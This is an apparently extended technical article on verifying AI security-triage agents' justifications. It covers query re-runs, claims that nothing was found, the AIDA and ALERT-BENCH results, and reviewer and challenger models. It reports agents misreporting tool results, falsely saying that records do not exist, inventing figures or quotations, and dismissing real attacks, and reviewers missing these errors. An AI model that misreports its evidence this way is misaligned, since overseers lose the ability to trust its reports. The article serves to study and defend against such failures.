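- Camel lets the model write its own analysis scripts in a restricted environment, and can trace a finding to the exact script and command.
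- FindEvil, which investigates Linux machines, blocks any code that could change the evidence.
- Protocol SIFT++ has a second agent that repeats the tool runs and tries to disprove the findings. It withdrew a claim about hidden malware that it had previously confirmed.

One judge also praised an entry that kept its signing key away from the agent, as Basu recommends.

### What such a gate can guarantee

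According to the SANS Institute announcement, the judges could compare how thorough the agents were "with fabrication effectively ruled out". This is reasonable for one kind of fabrication, because if the software works as described, an agent cannot record a finding that cites a tool call that never happened. A prompt instruction cannot guarantee this, since a model may not follow it.

The statement is too broad if "fabrication" includes invented values or conclusions. The announcement bases it on the fact that almost every entry blocked attempts to alter the evidence, but an agent that cannot change a log can still misreport it. The announcement also gives no count of false findings across the entries.

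The SANS Institute page on the winners goes further and calls the result a "solved-problem milestone". According to the page, the winning systems cannot record a finding unless it leads to a real file, line or hash. Mulder's check, as published, is weaker, because it confirms that a tool call exists, and one call can return thousands of lines. The witness developer also criticizes checks based on tool-call IDs, because an agent can cite a genuine list of processes and misreport the twelfth row.

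Such a gate would reject the claim about R9 on FIN-07 and pass the other four grounds. It would pass "blocked" because the search that returned R2 ran, and "known clean" because the lookup ran.

Mulder's published test results show how much can be wrong even after the citations pass the check. Evans ran Mulder with three models on a practice data-theft case for which NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a 20-item answer key. Each model worked through the case three times, and the table gives the median.

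| Model | Found related evidence | Gave the exact fact | Contradicted the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 75% | 20% | 20% |

The exact facts were details such as serial numbers, file names, times and counts. Claude found evidence related to nearly every item but gave the exact fact for fewer than half. Some of the gap may come from details the reports left out, so it doesn't measure how often Claude misquoted evidence. The claims in the last column are more worrying because they conflict with the known answers, even though the agent could submit only findings that cited real tool calls. The scores don't show whether the agent misread a value or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct one.

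Comparing the cited values with the record would catch misread values but not wrong conclusions. In an example from the PyPI page for witness, an agent claimed that a Windows process had contacted an attacker's server at 172.16.4.10, port 8080. The process, address and port all matched the record, but 172.16.4.10 is a private address, so the process had contacted another machine on the organisation's own network.

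## Re-running searches and testing claims that nothing was found

The checks described so far compare a justification with results the SOC has already saved. That comparison is weak when the saved result is zero rows. R5, for example, passed even though its search for scheduled tasks covered the wrong ten minutes. A checker has to examine the query as well as its result to find that fault.

### Re-running a query

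A checker can re-run a query in these steps:

1. Take the exact query from the software's own log of tool calls, not from the model's description of it.
2. Parse the query and confirm that every table and field in it exists.
3. Replace relative times with fixed ones. "The last hour" means 08:16 to 09:16 if the model searched at 09:16, but a different hour when the checker runs the query again.
4. Run the query through an account that can read logs but can't change or delete them.
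5. Compare the rows with the saved result and with the claim.

The second step matters because models invent field names. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on turning 230 plain-English requests into KQL, the query language of Microsoft's Sentinel and Defender, and ran the resulting queries through Microsoft's parser. Without a list of the available tables and columns, GPT-5 wrote valid syntax 90% of the time, but only 70% of its queries used columns that existed. For GPT-4o the figures were 97% and 27%. Given relevant table and column names and two worked examples, GPT-5 used real columns in 86% of its queries and GPT-4o in 88%.

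Both models are now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer columns. A parser catches the remaining errors with almost no extra work, and more reliably than a prompt instruction does. When Muzammil and colleagues added rules about respecting the schema to a small model's prompt, the share of its queries with real columns fell from 75% to 60%.

### Valid queries that ask the wrong question

A query can pass the parser and still search for the wrong thing. In an example from the same paper's introduction, the request is for devices that connected *to* the address 89.12.55.1 in the last week. The query filters on LocalIP, the device's own address, so it finds devices that connected *from* 89.12.55.1 instead. If that address belonged to an attacker's server, the query would almost certainly return nothing, and a model could report that no device had contacted the server.

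Some search services also discard part of a query or handle it incorrectly without raising an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The correct query returned 28,417 people. The same query with "vice_president" instead of the service's own term, "vp", returned zero. With the range written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", it returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size filter.

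The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led to such failures. The models noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in another 12% they invented a figure. Most of the researchers work for Monid, whose service they used to reach the search providers, and they could test only the providers in its catalogue.

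None of these was a SIEM, but security logs can behave the same way. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* warns that a mistyped operation name returns no results. Developers building a search tool for a model can prevent many of these errors by listing the permitted values in the tool's definition, so that software rejects anything else. In the *SilentProbe* tests, all 111 faulty calls that broke a machine-readable rule returned an error. When the rule appeared only as a sentence in the documentation, 44 of 61 faulty calls failed silently.

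When a query returns nothing, a checker has several ways to find out why. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write detection rules, tells agents to compare the column names with the schema, loosen exact text matches and remove the time filter. If rows appear after one of these changes, the checker knows which part of the query excluded them. It still has to read those rows, because a looser query also returns unrelated events.

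Removing one filter at a time can also expose a filter that the service ignored. Li and colleagues used this test: if the result stays the same without the filter, the filter may have done nothing. (It may also be that every record happened to satisfy it.)

The checker can also test a search by seeing whether it finds a record already known to exist. On FIN-07, the checker could keep the host and time filters from the R5 search but look for process starts instead of scheduled tasks. The search should return R1, in which Word starts PowerShell, but it doesn't because R1 falls outside the time window.

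### When an honest result does not repeat

If the query is sound but the re-run returns a different result, the model may have misreported the first one. There are also several innocent explanations, and the most common is probably that some logs arrived late.

The delay before log records become searchable varies a lot between sources. Microsoft gives an average of less than 10 seconds for Azure Monitor, the logging service that Sentinel builds on, but its activity logs take 3 to 20 minutes. Audit records for email and file sharing typically appear 60 to 90 minutes after the event, and Microsoft does not commit to a fixed time. An agent that starts work five minutes after an alert, as Google's does by default, could therefore search correctly and accurately report finding nothing, even though a checker running the same query later might find records.

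Detection rules can also miss events that arrive late. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and searches the previous five. An event that arrives two minutes late can miss the first run and be too old for the second, so the rule never raises an alert. Google's security platform reruns its rules about four hours later to catch late events, according to Google's *Understand rule detection delays*.

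To separate late records from misreported ones, a checker needs to know when the SIEM stored each record, as well as when the event happened. Many products keep both times. LogScale's *FAQ*, for example, distinguishes an event timestamp from an ingest timestamp. Let R(t) be the set of records that match the query and that the SIEM had stored by time t. If the model searched at t₀ and the checker searches at t₁, and nobody has deleted anything in between, then:

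R(t₀) ⊆ R(t₁)

The model's claim about its search should match R(t₀). Any records in R(t₁) but not in R(t₀) arrived later. The SOC should reopen the alert because these records may make the verdict wrong, even though they don't make the justification dishonest.

In Microsoft's products, the function ingestion_time() returns the time a record was stored. Microsoft describes the value as approximate, because storing a record can take several minutes. A checker should therefore leave the question open for records stored within a few minutes of t₀.

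If records arrive very late, a search by their original date may miss them no matter how long the checker waits. Azure Monitor keeps a record's event time only if the record arrives within two days, and otherwise replaces it with the time of arrival. If a laptop uploaded Friday's records on Tuesday, they would be dated Tuesday, and a search of Friday would not find them.

Logs also expire. Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days by default, and for a year for some services under its more expensive licences. A checker should compare the search window with the retention period and report "expired" instead of "nothing found" when the records are past that period.

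Search results can also depend on the searcher's permissions. In Microsoft's audit log, an administrator with restricted access sees only records of the users assigned to them. Restricted administrators cannot see some operations at all, including Set-Mailbox, which can forward a person's email to another address. An agent with a restricted account could therefore truthfully report that it found no such change, even if one had been made. The checker should first run the query with the agent's permissions to test whether the agent reported its results honestly, then run it with wider permissions to look for changes the agent could not see.

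Threat intelligence also changes. If the lookup of update.dll returned "no record" at 09:16 and a security company listed the file as malicious at 15:00, R4 would still be an accurate account of the 09:16 result. The checker needs the time of the lookup to see this. Stored events can change too, because SIEMs add context to them after they arrive. Google warns that this process can update an event up to 24 hours later.

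The saved result is the right thing to compare with the model's report, and a re-run is better for testing whether the verdict still holds. The software should save each result with the query, the time, the account and any row limit.

Built-in storage may not keep the search results needed to check a claim later. Microsoft keeps completed audit searches for 30 days. Sentinel saves query results with the alerts its rules raise, but if the results are too large, it saves none of them. Microsoft notes that a person who opens the results later then sees no data, which an analyst could easily mistake for a search that found nothing. Saving the row count separately would prevent this mistake.

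### What an absence claim needs

Re-running the R5 search would return zero rows again, because the query has not changed. This would show that the result is repeatable, but not that "nothing installed itself to survive a restart." An empty result supports a claim that something did not happen only if the search would have found the event had it occurred.

This can be put as a probability. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the event happened, and let d be the chance that the search would find it if it had. Assume that the search never returns a false match. If it returns zero rows, the chance that the event happened anyway is:

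p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that malware created a scheduled task on FIN-07. If a search has a 95% chance of finding such a task, an empty result lowers the probability to about 1%. If it has a 50% chance, the probability falls only to 11%. If the search could not have found the task at all, the probability stays at 20%.

In practice nobody knows d exactly, but a checker can test the things that determine it. The table applies these tests to R5.

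| What the search needs | R5 |
|---|---|
| The right host | The result does not name one, so the checker must read the query |
| The right kind of event and the right fields | It covers scheduled tasks, but malware can survive a restart in other ways |
| The right period | It ended at 09:10, four minutes before Word started PowerShell |
| A log source that was reporting throughout | The model did not check |
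| Enough time for the records to arrive | The justification gives no search time |
| A complete result | Zero rows, so no row limit cut it short |

The search period alone is enough to reject the claim, because it makes d zero for any task that PowerShell created. Code can catch this error without any knowledge of malware by checking that the search window extends past the event whenever a justification claims that nothing followed it.

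A checker usually needs a second search to prove that a source was reporting. Microsoft's monitoring agent sends a "heartbeat" record once a minute, so the checker can look for heartbeats from FIN-07 between 09:14 and the end of the window. A gap would mean that the machine was off, disconnected or no longer sending logs. But a machine can send heartbeats even if nobody has turned on the logging of new scheduled tasks. A record of the same type from the same machine is better evidence, such as one logged last week when an ordinary software update created a task.

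Row limits can undermine a claim that nothing else matched a search. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a study of agents that do office tasks, the search tools returned at most five results, a limit stated in their descriptions. An agent that received five calendar events still assumed that it had seen them all. A triage agent could make the same mistake by listing five workstations that contacted 203.0.113.45 and adding that no others did. If the number of rows equals the limit, the checker should treat the claim about other workstations as unproven.

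A better search for FIN-07 would cover scheduled tasks from 09:14 until, say, 10:00, and would be run after the logs had time to arrive. If it found nothing and the machine was sending logs, the AI could write that "no new scheduled task appeared on FIN-07 between 09:14 and 10:00". This claim is much narrower than the original, and an analyst could see that it doesn't cover other methods or later times.

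### Telling the model that a search failed

Developers can also put these warnings in the search result, so that the model reads them before it writes. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses when a tool reported an explicit error. An empty result is harder to handle because the tool worked, so the software must check whether the search was adequate.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested how models respond when a search tool warns that it found nothing reliable. They removed the passages that answered certain questions from a searchable copy of Wikipedia. The normal search tool then returned irrelevant passages, while a modified one returned the warning. With the normal tool, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted in an average of 24% of cases that they could not answer. With the warning, they did so in 84%. The rate was 79%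 when the tool returned only an empty list, and 92.5% when the warning also suggested answering "unknown".

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, admitted ignorance in only 3% of cases after the same message. They usually answered from memory, correctly in 39% of cases. The questions were about public facts that a model could have learned in training, unlike the contents of a SOC's logs, so the result may not apply to triage. It is still a good reason to test the search window in code rather than rely on a warning alone.

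### What agents did after empty searches

The best evidence on how triage agents treat empty results comes from ALERT-BENCH, the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through the SIEM Wazuh. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 benign. Of the attack alerts, 126 came from scanning for hidden web pages by guessing their addresses, and 94 came from scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites.

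Each agent received one alert and had to decide what to search for. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and had the same search tools, but they organised the work differently.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Most searches allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Reads each result before choosing the next search | 5 |
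| Self-Consistency | Takes the majority verdict of three ReAct investigations | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Self-Consistency dismissed 54.2% and Chain-of-Verification 70.2%, although they used five to seven times as many tokens.

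The agents were far more likely to dismiss an attack if their searches had returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in that situation, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. For Self-Refine the figures were 96.2% and 37.6%, and for Direct-Prompt 80.0% and 27.6%.

This association may not be causal. An attack that leaves few traces could be hard both to find and to recognise, which would produce the same pattern even if the empty results had no influence. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed similarly when they had data. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct retrieved no records much more often, which explains a good part of its worse score.

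Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, counting each approach's verdict separately. Of these, 937 were benign and 211 were attacks, so 18.4% of the dismissals were wrong. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so dismissing alerts at random would have been wrong about as often. The empty searches therefore gave the agents practically no information, as the formula above predicts when d is close to zero.

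The agents also did not search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Only Direct-Prompt found as much before dismissing as before escalating.

### Agents that reviewed their own verdicts

Two of the approaches let the model correct itself, and both made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

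Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification instead dismissed real attacks that it had escalated before the review, and its correct escalations fell from 121 to 67.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 verdict changes, the model had retrieved no new records since its first verdict. It reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in the input. If a SOC asks a model "are you sure?" about FIN-07, the verdict might change, but R5 would still cover the wrong ten minutes.

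### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system called AIDA, which splits the investigation between several agents. They share an investigation ledger, a log to which the software can add entries but in which it never overwrites any. An investigation goes as follows:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and records it in the ledger as successful, empty or failed.
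3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary, a second model role, receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for claims that the ledger doesn't support, evidence that contradicts the verdict, and missing evidence that could change it.
5. The Judge, a third role, decides the case or names the missing evidence and sends the Strategist back to search. There can be up to three rounds.

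The Judge applies a stricter standard to dismissing an alert than to escalating it. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while dismissal requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. On FIN-07, the Adversary should object that nobody had searched for scheduled tasks after 09:14, and the Judge should ask for that search.

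The Judge's instructions are looser than this description. They also allow dismissal if the alert's own content shows no sign of attack tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. Such a dismissal relies on a claim that nothing was found, based on a single record.

In one printed case, the Strategist proposed to escalate seven successful email logins by the same user within three minutes because they looked automated. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

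On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Only 12 of the alerts AIDA sent were false alarms. It ran an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, reversing the earlier pattern. It cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification.

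### How much the AIDA result shows

This is a very large improvement, but nearly all the attack alerts in the benchmark can be identified from their labels alone. Wazuh labels each alert with the rule that raised it, and two rules, both about web requests that end in an error, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Software that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would beat AIDA without reading any logs.

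The researchers compare systems by their F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. If TP is the number of attacks escalated, FP the number of benign alerts escalated and FN the number of attacks dismissed, then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The two-rule filter produced 220 true positives, 0 false positives and 5 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.99. AIDA scored 0.958 and Direct-Prompt 0.744.

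Nobody could write that filter without knowing the answers, and on another network the same rules might fire mostly on broken links. The other five approaches saw the same rule labels and did not benefit from them. But a high score on this sample mainly shows that a system recognises web scanning. Five attack alerts came from something other than web scanning, and AIDA missed four of them, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but a SOC would care more about these attacks than about another scan.

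AIDA's instructions also suit this kind of attack. The Strategist's instructions state that for scanning, the alert's content may be the only signal, and that finding no related events does not make the alert benign. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack. Keeping those alerts out of the test prevents memorisation, but the instructions may still be fitted to one attacker's methods.

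The Adversary and the Judge also probably did not reduce the number of missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a benign alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. The Strategist had therefore already proposed to escalate every attack that AIDA caught.

A smaller test on 300 of the alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. But it raised five false alarms, compared with one for the full system. The second and third roles seem to reduce false alarms, while the lower miss rate came from the first stage, which includes warnings about empty searches and a separate Executor. The study did not test the warnings and the Executor individually.

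The choice of model mattered more than any of this. On the same 300 alerts, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098 with the same roles, ledger and instructions.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on 337 alerts from a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but they did not run the other approaches on these alerts, so it is unknown how much of AIDA's advantage over them would remain.

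The one missed attack involved a faulty claim that nothing was found. An attacker was trying many web addresses in turn, which triggered the alert. The Strategist searched for the web address in the alert, which the attacker had tried only once, and found nothing except the alert itself. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted this search as sufficient. Searching for the attacker's own network address would probably have shown the rest of the scan.

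The study scored only verdicts. Each agent had to write a justification, and the Adversary had instructions to look for facts missing from the ledger, but the researchers did not report how often it found any. They also did not compare the 1,247 final justifications with the logs. That comparison would be fairly easy to run, because the transcripts contain every query and result.

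## Whether genuine evidence supports the conclusion

R1, the record of Word starting PowerShell on FIN-07, passes the checks described so far. The justification, however, treats this one event as proof that the activity is normal for finance staff. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Word started PowerShell on FIN-07 (R1).
2. Word regularly starts PowerShell on finance workstations during ordinary work.
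3. This start was like the ordinary ones, with a similar document and the same command.
4. Nothing else in the investigation points to an attack.
5. The activity is therefore harmless.

The model has a record for line 1 only, and R2 and R3 both count against line 4.

R1 is especially weak evidence because it is the event that raised the alert. A record supports a benign verdict only if it is likelier to appear in a harmless case than in an attack:

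odds of benign after the record = odds of benign before it × P(record | benign) / P(record | attack)

Every alert from this rule contains a record of Word starting PowerShell, whether the activity is malicious or benign. The probability of seeing that record is therefore 1 in both cases, so its presence doesn't change the odds that the activity is malicious. Details within the record, such as the command that PowerShell ran, could still change them.

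The table lists records that could supply what is missing.

| Missing premise | Record that could supply it |
|---|---|
| Finance workstations regularly do this | A search for the same pair of programs on those machines over the past month |
| FIN-07 itself has done it before | The host's own history |
| This start was an ordinary one | The full command and the document's name, compared with earlier starts |
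| The company approved it | A change ticket that covers this machine, this time and update.dll |

Any of these searches could also turn up evidence against the benign verdict. If no finance workstation had done this in a month, the alert would look more suspicious. A long history of the activity doesn't prove it is benign, because an intruder who arrived five weeks ago could have created that history. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving their agents access to change records, approved maintenance and the purpose of each machine, because some alerts stay ambiguous without them.

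*WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis on a triage agent tested in a working SOC, describes an investigation that handled missing evidence well. An administrator had removed 13 accounts from Enterprise Admins, the most powerful group on a Windows network, in about two seconds. Twelve of the accounts belonged to deactivated users, so it looked like a clean-up. The agent still left the alert for a person to review because it had not found the logon record that would show which computer the administrator's session came from, so it could not rule out a stolen password. It told the analyst to look for that record and for a change ticket.

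Models often fill such gaps from general knowledge. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether pieces of code contained a particular memory flaw. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of the explanations relied on claims about code or conventions that the model had not been shown. Claude Sonnet 5 declared one function safe because its input is always valid by "an accepted kernel convention". That may be true, just as Word may often start PowerShell in the finance department, but the evidence the model was given doesn't establish it.

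### Verbatim quotation in Holmes

Some developers require the model to quote its evidence word for word. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Holmes*, apply this rule to distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic until it stops working. Their system investigates as follows:

1. Counters on network equipment watch for unusual amounts of traffic.
2. A sample of the traffic shows the main protocol and the likely victim.
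3. Ordinary software builds an "evidence pack" from the captured packets. It contains a few representative packets with their readable text, a measure of how random their contents look and, for connections that use the TCP protocol, the share of each packet type.
4. A small language model, OpenPangu 7B, reads the pack and returns an attack type, a confidence score and two to six items of key evidence.

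Each item of key evidence must include at least one string copied exactly from the pack. The prompt also limits the attack types the model may choose for each protocol, and makes "Unknown" the preferred answer when the packets' structure is unclear.

Chen and colleagues list ten incidents from a 15-minute replay of recorded and simulated attacks. The model classified six correctly, and the table shows the other four. In a reflection attack, the attacker makes requests in the victim's name so that other servers send the victim unwanted traffic.

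| Evidence in the pack | Actual attack | Reported attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 98% of packets were acknowledgements only | ACK flood | SYN flood | 0.95 |
| Windows network names such as WORKGROUP | NetBIOS reflection | UDP flood | 0.85 |
| Database fields such as ServerName | MSSQL reflection | Other reflection | 0.93 |
| Headers that mention UPnP | SSDP reflection | Other reflection | 0.95 |

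The two "other reflection" answers are vague but not badly wrong, while the SYN flood answer plainly contradicts the packet data. A SYN packet requests a connection, and an ACK packet acknowledges a packet that has arrived. If 97.7% of the packets were acknowledgements only, at most 2.3% could have been connection requests. The model's input included this figure, so the model could have followed the rule by quoting it exactly and still reported a SYN flood.

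The model's confidence scores would not have helped an analyst spot the errors, since they averaged 0.92 for the four wrong answers and 0.87 for the six right ones. The model also drew different conclusions from the same database fields. In a later incident with the same ServerName and InstanceName fields, it correctly reported an MSSQL reflection.

The quotation rule exists only as an instruction in the prompt. The software checks that the model's output is valid JSON (a standard data format) with the right fields, and asks for a correction if it isn't. Chen and colleagues do not describe a check that each quoted string appears in the pack. Such a check would take a few lines of code and would catch invented quotations, but it would not catch the SYN flood case.

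Chen and colleagues say the rule significantly reduces hallucinations, but they report no run without it, so it is unknown how large this benefit is or whether it exists. The ten incidents are a selection they call representative, and all ten are attacks, so they provide no general accuracy rate and no evidence about closing harmless alerts. The logged evidence is still clearly useful in practice, because anyone who reads the 97.7% figure beside the words "SYN flood" can see the mistake.

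### Fixed rules for narrow claims

Code could have caught that mistake too. A rule might accept "SYN flood" only if connection requests make up more than half of the TCP packets. In the SYN flood that Holmes classified correctly, they made up 99.5%.

Triage has many claims like "normal for finance staff". A SOC could accept this one only if a search had covered, say, 20 finance workstations for 30 days and found the same behaviour on at least half of them. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but analysts can read, debate and change them. If no rule covers a claim, the software should mark it "unchecked" rather than treat it as having passed.

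Rules can check more of an argument if the model writes its reasoning in a structured form. Hu, Ahir and colleagues had models fill in a record of each variable, each memory operation, the resulting state and the final verdict. Code then checked that the variables existed in the program, the states came in a possible order, and the verdict agreed with the steps.

The reasoning was no better when the verdict was correct. The code found an impossible order of states in 39% of the records with a correct verdict and 39% of those with an incorrect one. For the other kinds of error, the two groups differed by at most five percentage points. If triage models behave similarly, a SOC can't infer from an agent's correct verdicts that its reasons are sound.

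### Reviewer models

No fixed rule can cover every claim in ordinary prose, so some developers use a reviewer model to check whether the evidence supports the claim. In the narrowest version, the reviewer gets one claim and the record it cites, and answers "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". It doesn't see the verdict or the first model's reasoning, so neither can influence its answer. Given R1 and the claim about finance staff, a good reviewer should answer "cannot tell".

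The argument for model reviewers is that they can handle paraphrase and catch faulty inferences that no rule covers, and that they cost far less than an analyst's time. Cyber Triage recommends using an independent model to check any facts and account of events that the first model added, such as using ChatGPT to check Claude's work.

How well this works depends heavily on the reviewer. Hu, Ahir and colleagues inserted known errors into structured records and asked three models to find them. The ranges in the table cover five types of software flaw.

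| Inserted error | Code | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumption | (no full code check) | 25–47% | 32–61% | 90–100% |
| Missing step | 59–71% | 10–44% | 63–79% | 94–100% |
| Impossible order of states | 100% | 0–50% | 62–91% | 100% |

Unsupported assumptions are the closest of these to the claim about finance staff, and GPT-4.1 missed more than half of them. Mistral looks excellent here, but it raised false alarms in up to 26% of cases on one of the other checks. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so newer reviewers may do better.

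Reviewers did worse when they read a free-form explanation and gave one overall judgement. They missed the problem in 86.8% of the cases where code had found an error in the structured record. This comparison is not quite fair, because the explanation and the record may not have contained the same errors. The wording of the review prompt also made a large difference. When the same reviewer judged the same explanations with an overall prompt and a step-by-step prompt, its judgements disagreed in 57% to 76% of cases.

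A reviewer can also invent evidence. In one sound record, GPT-4.1 reported a false change of state at "step 12, 15" that appeared in neither the record nor the program. A SOC should therefore apply the same grounding check to a reviewer's objections as to the original justification.

### Deference to reassuring tool output

Reviewers and investigators both read the output of other tools, which can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models notice such errors. They asked models to look for security flaws in program code and supplied notes from a static analyser, which is software that examines code without running it. They falsified some of the notes, claiming either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The model could refute either kind of note by reading the code.

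Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms, however, raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led the model to look for the safety check, which was there.

The model could usually detect a false assurance, but it often didn't check for one when answering. Its answers disputed only 28% of the false assurances, compared with 80% of the false alarms. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

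Liu and Gao repeated the experiment with seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly lower it in any. Qwen-plus, one of the models tested earlier, was an exception and disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

This is strong evidence about code review but only suggestive evidence about triage. A model that reads an assurance such as "blocked", "known clean" or "signed by Microsoft" in a tool result may stop investigating. A SOC with limited time for checking should start with the claims that support closing an alert.

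Liu and Gao also tried several remedies:

- Telling the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note, much as Holmes does, raised accuracy under false assurances by 11 points. After a correction for the number of remedies tried, this gain was not statistically significant.
- Printing the cited line of code beside the note had no effect, even when the line contradicted the note.
- Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but on new code the gain was smaller and not significant.
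- Checking each claim in a separate call, and then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on new code. For qwen-plus the rise was from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

The separate call is the best-supported remedy, and it works much like the narrow reviewer described above. In an earlier comparison, just removing the refuted claims helped only half as much, so telling the model what was wrong seems useful.

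However, the checker wrongly refuted 45% of the analyser's true concerns but only 2% of its true assurances. This bias may do little harm in code review, since deepseek-chat's accuracy with true notes did not fall in the final test. In triage, though, a reviewer with the same bias could delete genuine warnings and make a bad case for closure look better. A SOC should measure both error rates before it lets a reviewer delete anything.

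### Challengers that look for contrary evidence

A narrow reviewer checks whether a record supports a claim, while a challenger looks for reasons to reject the whole verdict, such as conflicting records, untested explanations or searches nobody ran. AIDA's Adversary and the second agent in Protocol SIFT++, from the Find Evil! contest, are challengers. A separate role makes sense because models that reviewed their own verdicts in the ALERT-BENCH tests made more errors than they fixed.

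WARDEN also has a challenger, which Zane tested on real alerts. The investigator calls it if the detection rule has a very high severity, the case involves ransomware or a web attack, or the investigator's score falls between 30 and 70. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a score below 30 means a false positive, so the challenger doesn't review other alerts that score below 30. For example, if WARDEN had given FIN-07 a score of 10, the alert would have closed without a challenge unless its rule had a very high severity.

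The challenger reviewed 35 of the 60 alerts in the trial. It raised two scores, lowered two, and changed no verdicts. Zane concludes that the challenger works as a cautious way to adjust confidence, and credits it with correcting attack labels and pointing out gaps that the investigator then filled.

The lack of changed verdicts is hard to interpret because, under its prompt, the challenger "should generally agree" if the evidence is varied and consistent with the reasoning. It might have agreed because the verdicts were right, or because it was following this instruction. Analysts rated 54 of the 60 investigations as good, which supports the first explanation. A better test would be to give the challenger some deliberately wrong verdicts and count how many it rejects.

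The challenger also depends on the investigator's account of the evidence. The prompt printed in the thesis supplies the original alert and the investigator's verdict file, including the investigator's description of its own steps. If the investigator described the FIN-07 connection as "blocked", the challenger would have no stored record to check that against. AIDA avoids this problem because its Adversary reads the search results.

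The AIDA tests do not show that the Adversary prevents wrong closures. When Tsegai and colleagues removed the Adversary in their smaller test on 300 alerts, the system caught two more attacks and raised three more false alarms. The difference in the overall score was small enough to be due to chance. When the Adversary made the final decision without the Judge, false alarms rose from one to nine.

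In the main test, the successful challenges only cleared false alarms, and WARDEN's challenger changed no verdicts. Neither trial therefore includes a case where a challenger stopped the investigator from dismissing a real attack, which is the error a SOC most needs it to catch.

### Why agreement is weak proof

Agreement between an investigator and a reviewer is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 8% of an investigator's claims are unsupported, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones. Let m be the share of unsupported claims that the reviewer also accepts. Among the claims that both models accept, the share that is unsupported is:

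0.08m / (0.08m + 0.92 × 0.9)

About 1% of the accepted claims are unsupported if m is 10%, but 7.8% are unsupported if m is 87%, in which case the review has achieved almost nothing.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer, and that they especially overrate models from their own provider. WARDEN's investigator and challenger both ran on Anthropic's models. Using different providers helps only partly, because two models may have the same gap in their knowledge, as Cyber Triage warns. If Claude rates it as plausible that "co1bld" is a Microsoft build machine, ChatGPT might too.

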